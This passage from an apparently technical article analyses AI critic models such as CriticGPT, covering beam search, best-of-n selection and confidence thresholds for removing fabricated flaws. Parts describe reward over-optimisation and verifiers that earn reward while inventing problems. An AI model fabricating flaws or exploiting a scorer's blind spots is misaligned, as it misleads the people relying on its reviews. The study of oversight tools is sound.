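By itself, the length modifier can only reduce missed flaws by increasing false claims, or the reverse. Only the reward model can improve this trade-off during the search, by selecting comments that are more likely than average to be true.

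Suppose the program forces the critic to add a comment, and each comment it might write has a 30% chance of naming a real flaw and a 70% chance of naming a fabricated one. If the program picked one of four continuations at random, the new comment would name a real flaw 30% of the time. If a perfect scorer picked instead, the new comment would name a real flaw whenever at least one of the four did, which happens 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴).

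A weak scorer would also help. Suppose it approves 70% of comments about real flaws and 40% of fabricated ones, and the program picks at random among the approved comments, or among all four if none are approved. The new comment would then describe a real flaw about 41% of the time. The critique would be no longer than one built by picking comments purely at random, but it would contain more real flaws and fewer fabrications, so the frontier would move outward.

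The gain shrinks as the critic runs out of real flaws to find. If only 5% of the critic's possible comments name a real flaw, the same weak scorer would pick one only about 8% of the time, and even a perfect scorer would do so only 19% of the time. If no flaws are left, the scorer can help only by preferring a shorter critique. FSBS is more complicated than this example, since it scores whole critiques and keeps two at a time, but it has the same limit.

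### What happened on the detected bugs

McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the modifier, chosen to match the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the critique lengths that the search produced. At these settings, CriticGPT's critiques quoted an average of two, three, four and five passages, respectively. The standard version of CriticGPT in the study uses the 50th-percentile setting.

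On the detected bugs, settings that made critiques more comprehensive also made them worse at avoiding nitpicks and fabrications. OpenAI describes the search as a way to configure the trade-off between hallucinations and detected bugs.

The curve shows how the critics compared with one another, not how many flaws they found or invented. Contractors saw four critiques of the same answer side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. The critique with the higher score on a question won that comparison, and a tie counted as half a win. McAleese and colleagues then converted the results to Elo ratings, best known from chess. If critics A and B have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, the estimated chance that A wins is 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)). A 50-point lead corresponds to a 57% win rate, and a 100-point lead to 64%.

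These win rates cannot be converted to recall or precision, because a critique that scores 2 out of 7 for comprehensiveness beats one that scores 1, just as a 7 would. The vertical axis combines nitpicks with fabrications, so the curve does not show how much each contributes to the worse results of longer critiques on that axis. Contractors rated each critique for fake problems rather than counting them, so the curve may understate how quickly fabrications accumulate in longer critiques.

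The study also tested CriticGPT without the search and ChatGPT with it, which helps to separate the effects of training from those of searching.

| Critic | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Baseline | More comprehensive, but never highly precise (4 to 7 quoted passages on average) |
| CriticGPT | Much more precise than ChatGPT, but can be less comprehensive | More comprehensive than without search (2 to 5 quoted passages on average) |

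Training alone made CriticGPT more cautious. McAleese and colleagues write that it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on the detected bugs because it had become more precise at the expense of recall and had received less fine-tuning compute. They also found that it had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The search at least partly made up for this loss by forcing longer critiques.

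A fairer comparison gives clearer evidence that CriticGPT's training helped. McAleese and colleagues trained another version of ChatGPT with a set-up and amount of training closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT without search had both higher precision and higher recall than this version on the detected bugs, so the training improved the trade-off between the two without FSBS. On the inserted bugs, the researchers estimate that matching CriticGPT without its special training would take about 30 times as much pre-training compute, though they call the extrapolation naive.

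The results for ChatGPT with the search are harder to interpret. It used the same reward model as CriticGPT, trained on critiques, but never became highly precise. ChatGPT may have written too few precise critiques for the reward model to choose from. Its longer lists of problems may also explain part of the difference in precision, since ChatGPT averaged four quoted passages even at its shortest setting, while CriticGPT's settings went down to two.

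On the detected bugs, contractors also preferred CriticGPT's critiques overall, choosing them over ChatGPT's in 62.7% of comparisons (69% confidence interval 59.6% to 65.8%) and over those of unaided contractors in 62.8% (60.5% to 65.1%). The more usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide but still above 50%. These figures are for CriticGPT with training and search together, so they don't measure the search's contribution separately.

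### Critics and people working together

Teams of contractors and CriticGPT did better than any of the models alone. McAleese and colleagues pre-filled the contractor's form with a critique from CriticGPT, and the contractor could then delete, edit or add comments. Contractors often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added new ones.

The teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT and fabricated fewer. On the detected bugs, they achieved a better tradeoff between catching and fabricating bugs than the models alone. Unaided contractors produced the fewest nitpicks and fabrications but missed more bugs. Other contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided contractors in 60.4% of comparisons (69% interval 58.0% to 62.8%).

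The contractors' deletions probably explain much of this, since they removed some of the false claims from the long list that the search supplied. Contractors could run the code and consult manuals, while the critic had only the question and the answer. This extra information improved the trade-off, as software tests did for Jin and Chen's filter. The work was slow, taking a median of about fifty minutes per critique. Because contractors added comments less often than they deleted them, flaws that CriticGPT missed were likely to be missing from the final critique too.

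In a separate experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competitive programming problem passed the tests, without running the code. Critiques did not significantly improve their accuracy, even on the hardest problems. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critics were at a disadvantage because OpenAI had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs, while the contractors saw only one critique of each solution. The experiment used an early critic without FSBS, so it did not test whether the search would have helped.

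CriticGPT could also find problems in answers that people had already approved. McAleese and colleagues ran the version without search on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said it had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who rated supposedly flawless answers without a critique gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

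The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. The result shows that CriticGPT could direct people to serious flaws outside code. But in the other 76%, the reported problem did not substantially lower the rating, so it may have been minor or fabricated. The study also used the reward model's scores to decide which answers people should review first.

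### What the study did not compare

McAleese and colleagues write that FSBS produces longer and more comprehensive critiques "with a reduced rate of hallucinations or nitpicks". CriticGPT with FSBS did have a lower rate than ChatGPT, but the two differ in training as well as search. To show that the search improves the tradeoff between comprehensiveness and fabrication, the study would have to compare CriticGPT with and without it while holding one of the two constant.

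When McAleese and colleagues added the search, both ChatGPT and CriticGPT generally caught a larger share of inserted bugs and wrote a larger share of comprehensive critiques on the bugs they detected. Both measures are forms of recall, and a critic can raise both by writing longer lists.

The search also uses much more computation than a single critique, since it generates and scores 28 candidates. Three comparisons would help to show where any benefit comes from:

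- Run the same search, but keep continuations at random and choose a final critique of the same length at random. Any advantage of FSBS over this version would come from the reward model.
- Sample 28 ordinary critiques and choose one with the same formula. Any advantage of FSBS would come from forcing quotations and extending the best critiques.
- Ask the critic in its prompt for the same number of comments. If this worked as well, the search would not be worth its cost.

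*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) runs a similar comparison to test whether critiques from a weak model help a stronger one improve its answers. It compares the method with letting the stronger model sample more answers without any critique, and with giving it a randomly chosen critique. If the chosen critiques help more than the random ones, their quality must matter, and not just the chance to revise.

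*Fix Bugs with Transformer through a Neural-Symbolic Edit Grammar* (2022) compares two scorers on the output of the same beam search. Its program suggests repairs for faulty code, and 24.04% of them are correct if it makes a suggestion every time. Withholding the lowest-scoring suggestions can raise precision to 50%. At that precision, recall is 38.4% with a separate reranking score, but only 22.4% with the beam search's own probabilities. The reranking score gave higher recall at every level of precision. The CriticGPT study doesn't make this kind of comparison between its reward model and a simpler score.

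### How a flawed reward model can mislead the search

Searching for high scores also finds critiques whose scores are too high. If equally good critiques had independent random errors in their scores, the top-scoring critique's error would average about two standard deviations with 28 critiques and about one with four. FSBS candidates share much of their text, so their errors are not independent and the effect is probably smaller.

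*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) describes a reasoning problem in which beam search, with 12 candidates at one step, chose a path to the wrong answer over a path to the right one because the wrong path scored just 0.009 higher. In the 25 cases where keeping one path led to the right answer and keeping four did not, the wrong path consistently scored higher. Keeping four paths instead of one barely changed the success rate of one model, Qwen (71.4% versus 71.3%).

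In these results, the score was perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to the model. OpenAI's reward model was trained on human ratings of critiques and should be a better guide, but it could still give a high score to a fabricated flaw that sounds convincing, particularly if contractors had trouble checking similar claims during training. CriticGPT had already been trained to write critiques that this reward model scores highly, so searching with the same reward model would not correct such a mistake and might make it more common. The contractors who evaluated the critiques came from the same pool as those who had supplied the training ratings, so the results would not reveal mistakes that both groups tend to miss.

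Beam search can also discard a good path too early. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs cases in which beam search discards every text with the right first step, unless the number of texts it keeps grows exponentially with their length. It also notes that beam search does nothing to preserve variety. FSBS keeps only two critiques after each round, and both may start with the same comments. A critique with a dull first comment might lead to the most serious bug, but FSBS drops it if two others score higher.

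FSBS's design makes this less damaging. The reward model scores complete critiques, which it was trained to rate, rather than fragments. The final pool also contains all 28 candidates, including those the program stopped extending. But the score reflects the quality of the current critique, not what the critic would find if it continued.

### After CriticGPT

No replication or later use of FSBS appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The evidence for it therefore comes from one study, which used GPT-4-era models and mostly short pieces of code. OpenAI did not release the dataset.

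Maja Trębacz, who proposed and implemented the search, later led the work on OpenAI's code reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues say that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was built for simpler tasks and was not suitable for deployment. Their reviewer is a reasoning model that can read the whole code base and run code, and developers steer it with written instructions instead of a length modifier. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when they gave it access to the repository and the ability to run code, so the improvement in that case came from better information.

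Other researchers have continued to train critics and run them repeatedly, using different methods. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a critic called CTRL, based on the open model Qwen2.5-Coder. The paper measures how accurately CTRL identifies correct solutions and how much solutions improve when revised using its critiques. The first measure doesn't assess the critic's reasons, so the results provide little evidence about fabricated flaws. Dong cites the CriticGPT study but combines the auditor's repeated readings without a reward model.

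## What does choosing the best of several critiques add?

A developer can also run the critic several times on the same answer and choose among the finished critiques. In *best-of-n* selection, the critic writes *n* critiques, a scorer rates each one, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. *Rejection sampling* discards every critique that scores below a fixed threshold, so it may return several critiques or none. Some papers use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n. Unlike Force Sampling Beam Search, which builds critiques comment by comment, best-of-n can only return a critique that the critic would have written anyway.

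### Sound and fabricated claims come in bundles

Suppose every critique contains four claims, and each claim has a 75% chance of being sound, independently of the others. All four claims are then sound in 32% of critiques (0.75⁴). A perfect scorer choosing from eight critiques would find a wholly sound one 95% of the time.

A weaker scorer helps much less. If it approves 70% of wholly sound critiques and 40% of the others, and the program picks at random among the approved ones, only about 45% of the chosen critiques would be wholly sound. More samples would not raise that share, because the approved critiques would still contain the same mixture.

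Choosing whole critiques also wastes good claims. The eight critiques contain 24 sound claims on average, counting repeats, but the reader sees only the four claims in the chosen critique. If the only critique that names the most serious bug also contains a fabrication, the two can only be kept or rejected together. Longer critiques make this worse. If each had ten claims, only 6% would be wholly sound, and the critic would have to write 52 critiques to have a 95% chance of producing at least one that was.

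Real samples are not independent either, since a critic that misreads a function may repeat the same false complaint every time. In *RTLC*, Morandi (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick the better answer in each of 350 pairs, ten times per pair. On some pairs, all ten judgements contained the same mistake. The same model then read all ten judgements and gave a final verdict, which was right 78.6% of the time, compared with 77.7% for a majority vote over the ten, a difference of only three pairs.

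### What the scorer rewards

Even a scorer that correctly labels every claim as true or false needs a rule for comparing critiques. Suppose an answer has five real flaws, and the critic has written three critiques of it. The table shows how three rules would score them, with each rule's choice in bold.

| Critique | Real flaws | Fabricated flaws | Precision | Real minus fabricated | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
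| Short | 1 | 0 | **100%** | 1 | 0.33 |
| Medium | 3 | 1 | 75% | **2** | 0.67 |
| Long | 5 | 4 | 56% | 1 | **0.71** |

A scorer that rewards only soundness will favour short critiques. If each claim independently has a 75% chance of being sound, a critique with one claim is wholly sound 75% of the time, and a critique with four claims only 32% of the time. The selected critiques would therefore include fewer fabricated flaws, but also fewer real ones.

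*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is optimal for best-of-n. But the correct ranking of critiques depends on how much harm a fabricated flaw does compared with a missed one. A developer who wants completeness to count has to include it in the score. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) includes a prompt that computes a critique's precision, recall and F1 against critiques written by people. F1 credits completeness, but it requires human critiques of the same material, so it is more useful for training or testing than for everyday selection.

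### Choosing among single-point critiques

Saunders and colleagues tested best-of-n in 2022 on critiques of summaries. They had asked the people who wrote their training examples to make only one point per critique, which largely avoids the bundling problem. The critic also scored the critiques. The researchers had trained it on about 42,000 human judgements of whether a critique of a summary was valid and helpful, and used its probability of "yes" as the score.

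One study measured the value of a critique by how well it helped a person choose between summaries. The person rated how valid and severe each summary's critique was, and the summary with the less damaging critique won. The person chose better summaries when each critique was the highest-scoring of eight than when the model wrote only one. Seeing all eight critiques led to even better choices, so the scorer must have been discarding some useful ones.

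Showing people several critiques also worked well when they were looking for flaws themselves. In the main experiment, they saw up to eight critiques, sorted by score, with duplicates removed. When a summary contained a deliberately hidden flaw, they found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the resulting critiques valid, compared with 73% without help. Recall rose with almost no loss of precision because people decided which critiques to use.

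In an earlier test, people wrote an average of 0.74 critiques per summary without help, 1.06 when they saw four of the model's critiques and 1.31 when they saw eight. They took almost the same time with eight as with none, a little over six minutes. If readers can check claims this quickly, choosing a single critique for them may throw away useful information.

The scorer also had trouble distinguishing important flaws from trivial ones. For one summary about human rights policy, the top-scoring critique, at 0.730, made the correct but trivial point that "principals" should be "principles". Two critiques that wrongly proposed adding a letter to "principals" scored only 0.127 and 0.151.

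Saunders and colleagues used the highest score among *N* critiques to tell honest summaries from misleading ones. Accuracy improved as *N* grew, but it seemed to level off below what the same model achieved when asked directly whether the summary had flaws. They suggest this may be because the scorer gives nitpicks higher scores than severe criticisms.

The researchers also had the model revise its summaries. Revising with a critique seemed to work better than revising without one only when the critique was the best of several. But writing several revisions without a critique and keeping the best seemed to be a better use of the same amount of computation. Both results were noisy.

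### When the best choice is no critique

Best-of-n, like Force Sampling Beam Search, returns a critique even when the answer is sound. Rejection sampling can return nothing if every critique scores below a threshold, but this is reliable only if scores are comparable across answers. A reward model trained only to rank critiques of the same answer may not produce comparable scores, because its training never compares critiques of different answers. A threshold that works for one answer might then reject every critique of another.

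Saunders and colleagues published the scores for eight critiques of a summary about coronavirus measures, six of which people had judged helpful. A threshold of 0.5 would keep four of the six helpful critiques and one of the two unhelpful ones. The share of helpful critiques would rise only from 75% to 80%, and the reader would lose a third of the helpful ones. One summary is too few to show how well the scorer works on average, so the developer would need to repeat the calculation on a larger sample.

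Generating new critiques until one passes is especially risky. The weak scorer in the earlier example passes 40% of critiques that contain a fabrication. If the answer is sound and every critique of it contains a fabrication, a single attempt produces a false alarm 40% of the time, and allowing up to eight attempts produces one 98% of the time.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe the same limit in code generation. A model can keep writing solutions until one passes the tests, but imperfect tests also pass some wrong solutions, and resampling cannot make that less likely. When the researchers accounted for the harm of accepting wrong solutions, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

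A developer can also reject the weakest critiques and combine the rest. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled critiques that rate an AI model's responses from 1 to 10. They used a second reward model to select the better critiques, then added up the ratings from those. They report that this works better than adding up every critique's ratings. But their benchmarks test the ratings, and a critique can give the right rating while making false claims.

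### Choosing which answers to review first

McAleese and colleagues used the reward model to decide which answers to review first. Starting with the answers whose critiques scored highest raised the chance of catching a problem and lowered the rate of hallucinations, but the paper gives no figures for either effect.

This method selects answers and leaves the critiques unchanged. Suppose CriticGPT has critiqued 100 answers, 24 of the critiques name a serious flaw, and reviewers have time for only 25 answers. If they chose at random, they would see about 6 of the serious flaws. If they chose the answers with the 25 highest-scoring critiques, and 15 of those critiques named a serious flaw, precision among the reviewed answers would rise from 24% to 60%. Reviewers would still miss the other 9 serious flaws.

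That helps when reviewers' time is short, but it doesn't show that the critic has improved. It also tends to leave the flaws that the critic explains least convincingly until last, because those critiques score lower. If these are the subtle flaws, reviewers may never reach them.

### Why more samples can make the choice worse

A larger *n* gives the scorer more good critiques to choose from, but also more critiques that it wrongly scores highly. Researchers call it *reward over-optimisation* when selecting for a high score starts to reduce real quality.

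For example, suppose each critique makes one claim, which has a 30% chance of naming a real flaw, a 69% chance of being a fabrication that the scorer recognises, and a 1% chance of being a confident, hard-to-check fabrication that the scorer ranks above everything else. If we sample n critiques, the chosen one names a real flaw when the sample contains at least one real flaw and no confident fabrications. The probability of this is 0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ.

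| Critiques sampled | Chance that the chosen critique names a real flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 28 | 75% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

This scorer would be wrong only 1% of the time in a test on ordinary critiques, but the critique it scores highest out of 500 is almost always a fabrication.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for ordinary model responses. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of one large reward model as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used those to choose the best of *n* responses. As *n* grew, true quality rose and then fell. It followed the formula

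*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*).

Here *R* is the gain in true quality, *d* measures how far selection has moved the output away from a typical response, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gain peaks when *d* = *α*/(2*β*). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

Because *d* grows slowly, from 1.10 at 8 samples to 2.43 at 1,000, most of the benefit comes early. If *α* were four times *β*, true quality would peak at about 150 samples, but 8 samples would already provide about 80% of the maximum gain. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models and more training data raised true quality. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

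Random scoring errors alone would not explain the decline. If errors are independent of quality and both are normally distributed, the real share of the apparent gain is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. When the two variances are equal, half the gain is real, and true quality keeps rising with the score. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that another kind of error must be involved. The scorer may make larger mistakes on unusual outputs, such as the confident fabrications in the example.

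*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports a similar decline with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the chosen answers peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. On harder reasoning tasks from BigBench-Hard, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

Their remedy lowers the score of unusual answers. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. When it predicts poorly for a new answer, that answer is probably unlike those the reward model can score reliably, so the program subtracts a penalty from its score. On GSM8K, this raised peak accuracy to 82.6% and accuracy at 512 samples to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy at 512 samples rose only to 11.0%. Using the penalty alone gave 22.1%, so the reward model's scores were unreliable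 on those tasks.

A similar penalty might help a critic by removing fabrications, but it could also remove a critique that names a rare and serious bug, because such a critique may be unusual too.

The decline can begin with very few samples. In *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026), a study of robot control, the predicted quality of the chosen action kept rising as the number of candidates grew, but the robot's success rate collapsed. On every task where the robot succeeded at all, four candidates did at least as well as any larger number.

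Selection can also make a model's stated confidence less reliable. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) proves that this can happen even with an error-free verifier, if the scorer never ranks a more confident output below a less confident one when both pass the verifier's check. A critic's stated confidence would then be less useful for deciding which of its claims to investigate.

All of these studies are about selecting answers, actions or confidence reports, so they do not show how many critiques a developer can safely sample. That number depends on the scorer, and developers have to find it by testing critiques.

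### When selection moves the frontier outward

The scorer has to separate real flaws from fabricated ones among critiques of the same length. If two critiques of an answer each make four claims, the one with more real flaws must contain fewer nitpicks or fabrications. A scorer that tends to choose it raises both recall and precision, which moves the frontier outward. In the four-claim example, the average critique contains three sound claims, and a perfect scorer choosing among eight critiques would pick one with about 3.95 on average. These gains in recall require the sound claims to name different flaws.

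If the scores of equally long critiques are unrelated to how many real flaws they contain, selection can only favour longer or shorter critiques, which moves the critic along its existing frontier.

As with Force Sampling Beam Search, a developer can test what choosing the best critique adds by comparing each chosen critique with a random one of the same length. Saunders and colleagues' experiment comes close to this test. Both the best-of-eight critique and the single critique were meant to make only one point, so longer critiques are unlikely to explain the better choices that followed. But the experiment measured how useful and severe the criticisms were, and did not count fabrications separately.

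The test should also examine the highest-scoring critiques closely, because those are the ones that best-of-n returns. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a similar check of the top of the scorer's range before deployment. The check needs a source of truth independent of the scorer, because the scorer's mistakes can't be detected from its scores alone.

The way developers train a scorer affects whether it can pass. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier that reads mathematical proofs, lists their problems and gives each proof a score. If training rewards only an accurate score, the verifier can earn full reward on a flawed proof while inventing the problems it lists. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. A scorer for critiques needs similar training on the claims in them, because training only on whether verdicts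 are correct does not teach it to penalize false explanations.

In *Critique to Verify* (2025), a verifier trained on unbalanced data learned to mark almost every solution as wrong. Training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions fixed this.

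## Can confidence thresholds and second checks remove fabricated flaws without losing real ones?

A developer who filters a critique claim by claim can delete a fabricated flaw and keep the real ones. A developer who chooses between whole critiques cannot do this. The filter may delete every claim whose confidence score falls below a threshold, or it may be a second check of each claim by a model or a program. A filter cannot find flaws that the critic missed, so recall can only stay the same or fall. Its value depends on how many real flaws it deletes along with the fabricated ones.

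### How a filter changes precision and recall

Leaving nitpicks aside, suppose that a share *s* of the real flaws and a share *f* of the fabricated ones pass the filter. If the critic starts with precision *p* and recall *r*, then

new precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

new recall = *rs*

Suppose a set of answers contains 100 real flaws, and the critic makes 120 claims, 60 of which identify real flaws. Its precision is 50% and its recall is 60%. A filter that passes 90% of the real flaws and 30% of the fabricated ones keeps 54 real flaws and 18 fabricated ones, which raises precision to 75% but lowers recall to 54%.

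The filter multiplies the odds that a claim is real by *s*/*f*. In the example, *s*/*f* is 3, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1. If the filter deletes claims at random, *s* equals *f* and precision stays the same.

When few claims are real, even a good filter leaves mostly fabrications. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the data-transfer project curl permanently closed its bug bounty programme after AI-generated reports pushed the share of submissions confirmed as bugs below 5%. The filter in the example would raise precision from 5% to only about 14%.

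A developer can make up for the lost recall by asking the critic for a longer list and then filtering it. Suppose the longer list has 75% recall and 35% precision. After the same filter, it has 67.5% recall and 62% precision, both higher than the critic's original 60% and 50%. This assumes that the filter is as accurate on the extra claims as on the others, which may be optimistic if the extra claims are more doubtful.

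### Where confidence scores come from

A threshold needs a score for every claim, and developers usually get one in one of three ways:

- Token probabilities: the developer asks a model whether the claim is correct and uses the probability it gives to the word "yes". This requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.
- Stated confidence: the critic writes a number beside each claim. This works with any model and costs almost nothing.
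- A separate scoring model: the developer trains or prompts another model to rate each claim.

Agreement between several sampled critiques can also serve as a score, but it requires running the critic many times.

*BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer used at ByteDance, in which one fine-tuned model writes comments and another acts as a filter, deciding whether to keep each one. ByteDance added the filter because further training of the first model had not removed enough of its hallucinations and factual errors. The filter answers yes or no before giving its reasons, so the system can act on the first word without waiting for the rest.

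A critic can be confident about an invented problem, so filtering by stated confidence is easy but can let fabricated flaws through. Jin and Chen found that many false rejections of correct code came with confident explanations based on unstated requirements or speculative failures.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence threshold can separate real flaws from fabricated ones only if the scores *discriminate*, meaning that real flaws tend to score higher. This is different from being *calibrated*, which means that the scores match actual frequencies, so that 80% of the claims scored at 80% are real.

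A critic's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated but useless for filtering, as when half of its claims are real and it gives every claim 50%. A critic that gives every real flaw 99% and every fabricated one 98% is badly calibrated, but a threshold between those scores removes every fabrication and no real flaws.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measured both properties in language models that judged which of two responses people would prefer. The table shows results for two of the models on MT-Bench, a set of conversations. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct judgement scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is about 0.5 for an uninformative score and 1 for a score that perfectly separates correct judgements from wrong ones.

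| Model | Source of score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Token probability | 0.185 | 0.741 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Stated confidence | 0.096 | 0.484 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Token probability | 0.234 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Stated confidence | 0.114 | 0.450 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated in both cases but no better than chance at separating correct judgements from wrong ones. Across four models and three benchmarks, its AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.50, compared with 0.66 to 0.80 for token probability. The models were older and judged preferences rather than flaws, so newer critics may do better. Developers should still measure this separation directly, because good calibration does not guarantee it.

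Recalibrating confidence scores without changing their order does not improve the tradeoff between removing fabricated flaws and keeping real ones, because any threshold on the new scores keeps the same claims as some threshold on the old ones. For example, if four claims have scores of 95%, 90%, 80% and 60%, and the developer corrects these to 70%, 55%, 40% and 20%, a threshold of 50% on the new scores keeps the same two claims as a threshold of 85% on the old ones.

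Correcting the critic's confidence scores can improve the tradeoff between real and fabricated flaws only if it changes how the claims rank. For instance, if the critic fabricates security flaws more often than arithmetic errors, the developer could lower the scores of security claims more than those of arithmetic claims. Some doubtful security claims would then rank below arithmetic claims they had previously outscored.

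Poor calibration makes thresholds hard to transfer between critics. *APTInvestBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that investigate cyberattacks, tested deleting every claim with confidence below 0.9. GPT-6 Astra's reports kept 99.3% of their citation coverage, a measure of the evidence they cite, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's kept 46.4%.

Filtering also removed 57.0% of the citations to background records in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reports, about the same as the share of coverage it removed (53.6%). Filtering with GPT-5.5's scores was more selective, removing 74.8% of its background citations and 38.3% of its coverage. This is only indirect evidence about fabrication, because a background record can be legitimate context and the benchmark's labels do not establish whether a claim is correct.

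### Choosing a threshold

Kwon traces the theory of rejecting doubtful cases to Chow, who in 1970 analysed how a classifier can make fewer errors by declining to answer some cases. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener named this the risk-coverage trade-off. *Coverage* is the share of cases the classifier answers, and *risk* is its error rate on those.

In the filter example, 72 of the 120 claims survive, so coverage is 60%. Of those 72, 18 are fabricated, so risk is 25%. The filter also deleted 6 of the 60 real flaws. Coverage, risk and precision don't measure that loss, so the developer has to measure recall as well.

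If the confidence scores are calibrated, the best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose missing a real flaw is four times as harmful as showing the reader a fabricated one. The developer should then keep a claim with probability *q* of being real when 4*q* > 1 − *q*, or when *q* is above 20%. A threshold of 90% makes sense only if showing a fabricated flaw is nine times as harmful as missing a real one.

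### Thresholds with a guarantee

A developer may prefer to set a target, such as 90% precision, and find the threshold that meets it. A simple method is to label a sample of claims and choose the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the claims kept are real, but this is unreliable when the sample is small. If the true precision above a threshold is 80%, a sample of 20 claims above it will show 90% or more about 21% of the time. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one will meet the target by luck.

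In *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025) present BARGAIN, a method for choosing a confidence threshold to meet a precision target. They designed it for sorting large collections of documents with a cheap model, using an expensive model to label a small sample. The user sets the target and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%. BARGAIN starts with a high threshold and labels enough documents above it to test whether precision meets the target. If it does, BARGAIN tries a lower threshold, which keeps more documents. It stops when a threshold appears to miss the target.

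An earlier method, SUPG, relied on a statistical approximation that is accurate only for very large samples. In some of Zeighami and colleagues' tests, it missed its target more than 75% of the time, even though the user had allowed a failure rate of only 10%.

BARGAIN's precision guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but recall is then likely to be low. BARGAIN treats the expensive model's answers as correct, so it guarantees only agreement with that model. To guarantee that a critic's claims are real, a developer would need labels from people or another reliable source.

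Badshah and colleagues use a simple rule to limit the error rate of an AI judge. They count how many judgements in a labelled sample pass a threshold and how many of those are wrong. A threshold qualifies if

number wrong + 1 ≤ α × number accepted

where α is the highest acceptable error rate. With α at 10%, a threshold that accepts 60 judgements can have at most 5 wrong ones. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next judgement is wrong. The method then picks the loosest threshold that qualifies. If none does, it rejects everything.

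The guarantee holds on average over many possible samples and new cases, so the error rate after a particular calibration can exceed 10%. BARGAIN instead limits the chance that a single run misses its target.

Badshah and colleagues also improve the confidence scores. Judges often favour whichever response they see first, so the method presents each pair in both orders and averages the probabilities. If the judge prefers response A with a probability of 90% in one order and 40% in the other, the average is 65%, and the judgement counts as uncertain. Unlike recalibration, averaging changes how the judgements rank by confidence, and it raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5 14B on MT-Bench from 0.704 to 0.777. But a single flagged claim has no second response to swap with, and Badshah and colleagues leave judgements of single items to future work.

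With a target error rate of 10%, the guarantee held in tests but could discard many correct judgements. On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5 7B was wrong in 26.9% of cases when it answered everything. Accepting only judgements with at least 90% confidence reduced the error rate only slightly, to 25.1%. The guaranteed threshold reduced it to 9.7%, but accepted only 24.6% of judgements and kept about 30% of the correct ones. For Llama 3.1 70B, the guaranteed threshold accepted 54.3% of judgements and kept about 64% of the correct ones.

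All of these guarantees assume that the labelled sample resembles later cases. In the filter example, suppose a developer sets the threshold on code where half of the critic's claims are real, and precision after filtering is 75%. If the critic then reviews better code, where only 20% of its claims are real, the filter still passes the same shares of real and fabricated flaws, but precision falls to 43%. A new model or prompt can also change the scores.

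Kwon cites an experiment by Kotte (2026) in which a fixed threshold of this kind missed its target in 14 of 16 transfers from one dataset to another. Code benchmarks are likely to cause such failures. *ZeroFalse* (2025), a study of filters for security warnings, notes that synthetic benchmark programs often contain comments and descriptive variable names that don't reflect the complexity of production code. A threshold that works on these programs may let through many more fabrications on production code.

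### Checking claims with a second model

A second model can check each claim by returning to the work under review. *DeepSeekMath-V2* argues that this is easier than finding problems from scratch, because the checker knows where to look. Its *meta-verifier* reads a mathematical proof together with a verifier's analysis of it, and rates the analysis as follows:

- 0 if none of the reported problems is reasonable
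- 0.5 if only some are reasonable, or if all are reasonable but the analysis has errors of expression or gives the proof the wrong score
- 1 if the analysis has none of these faults

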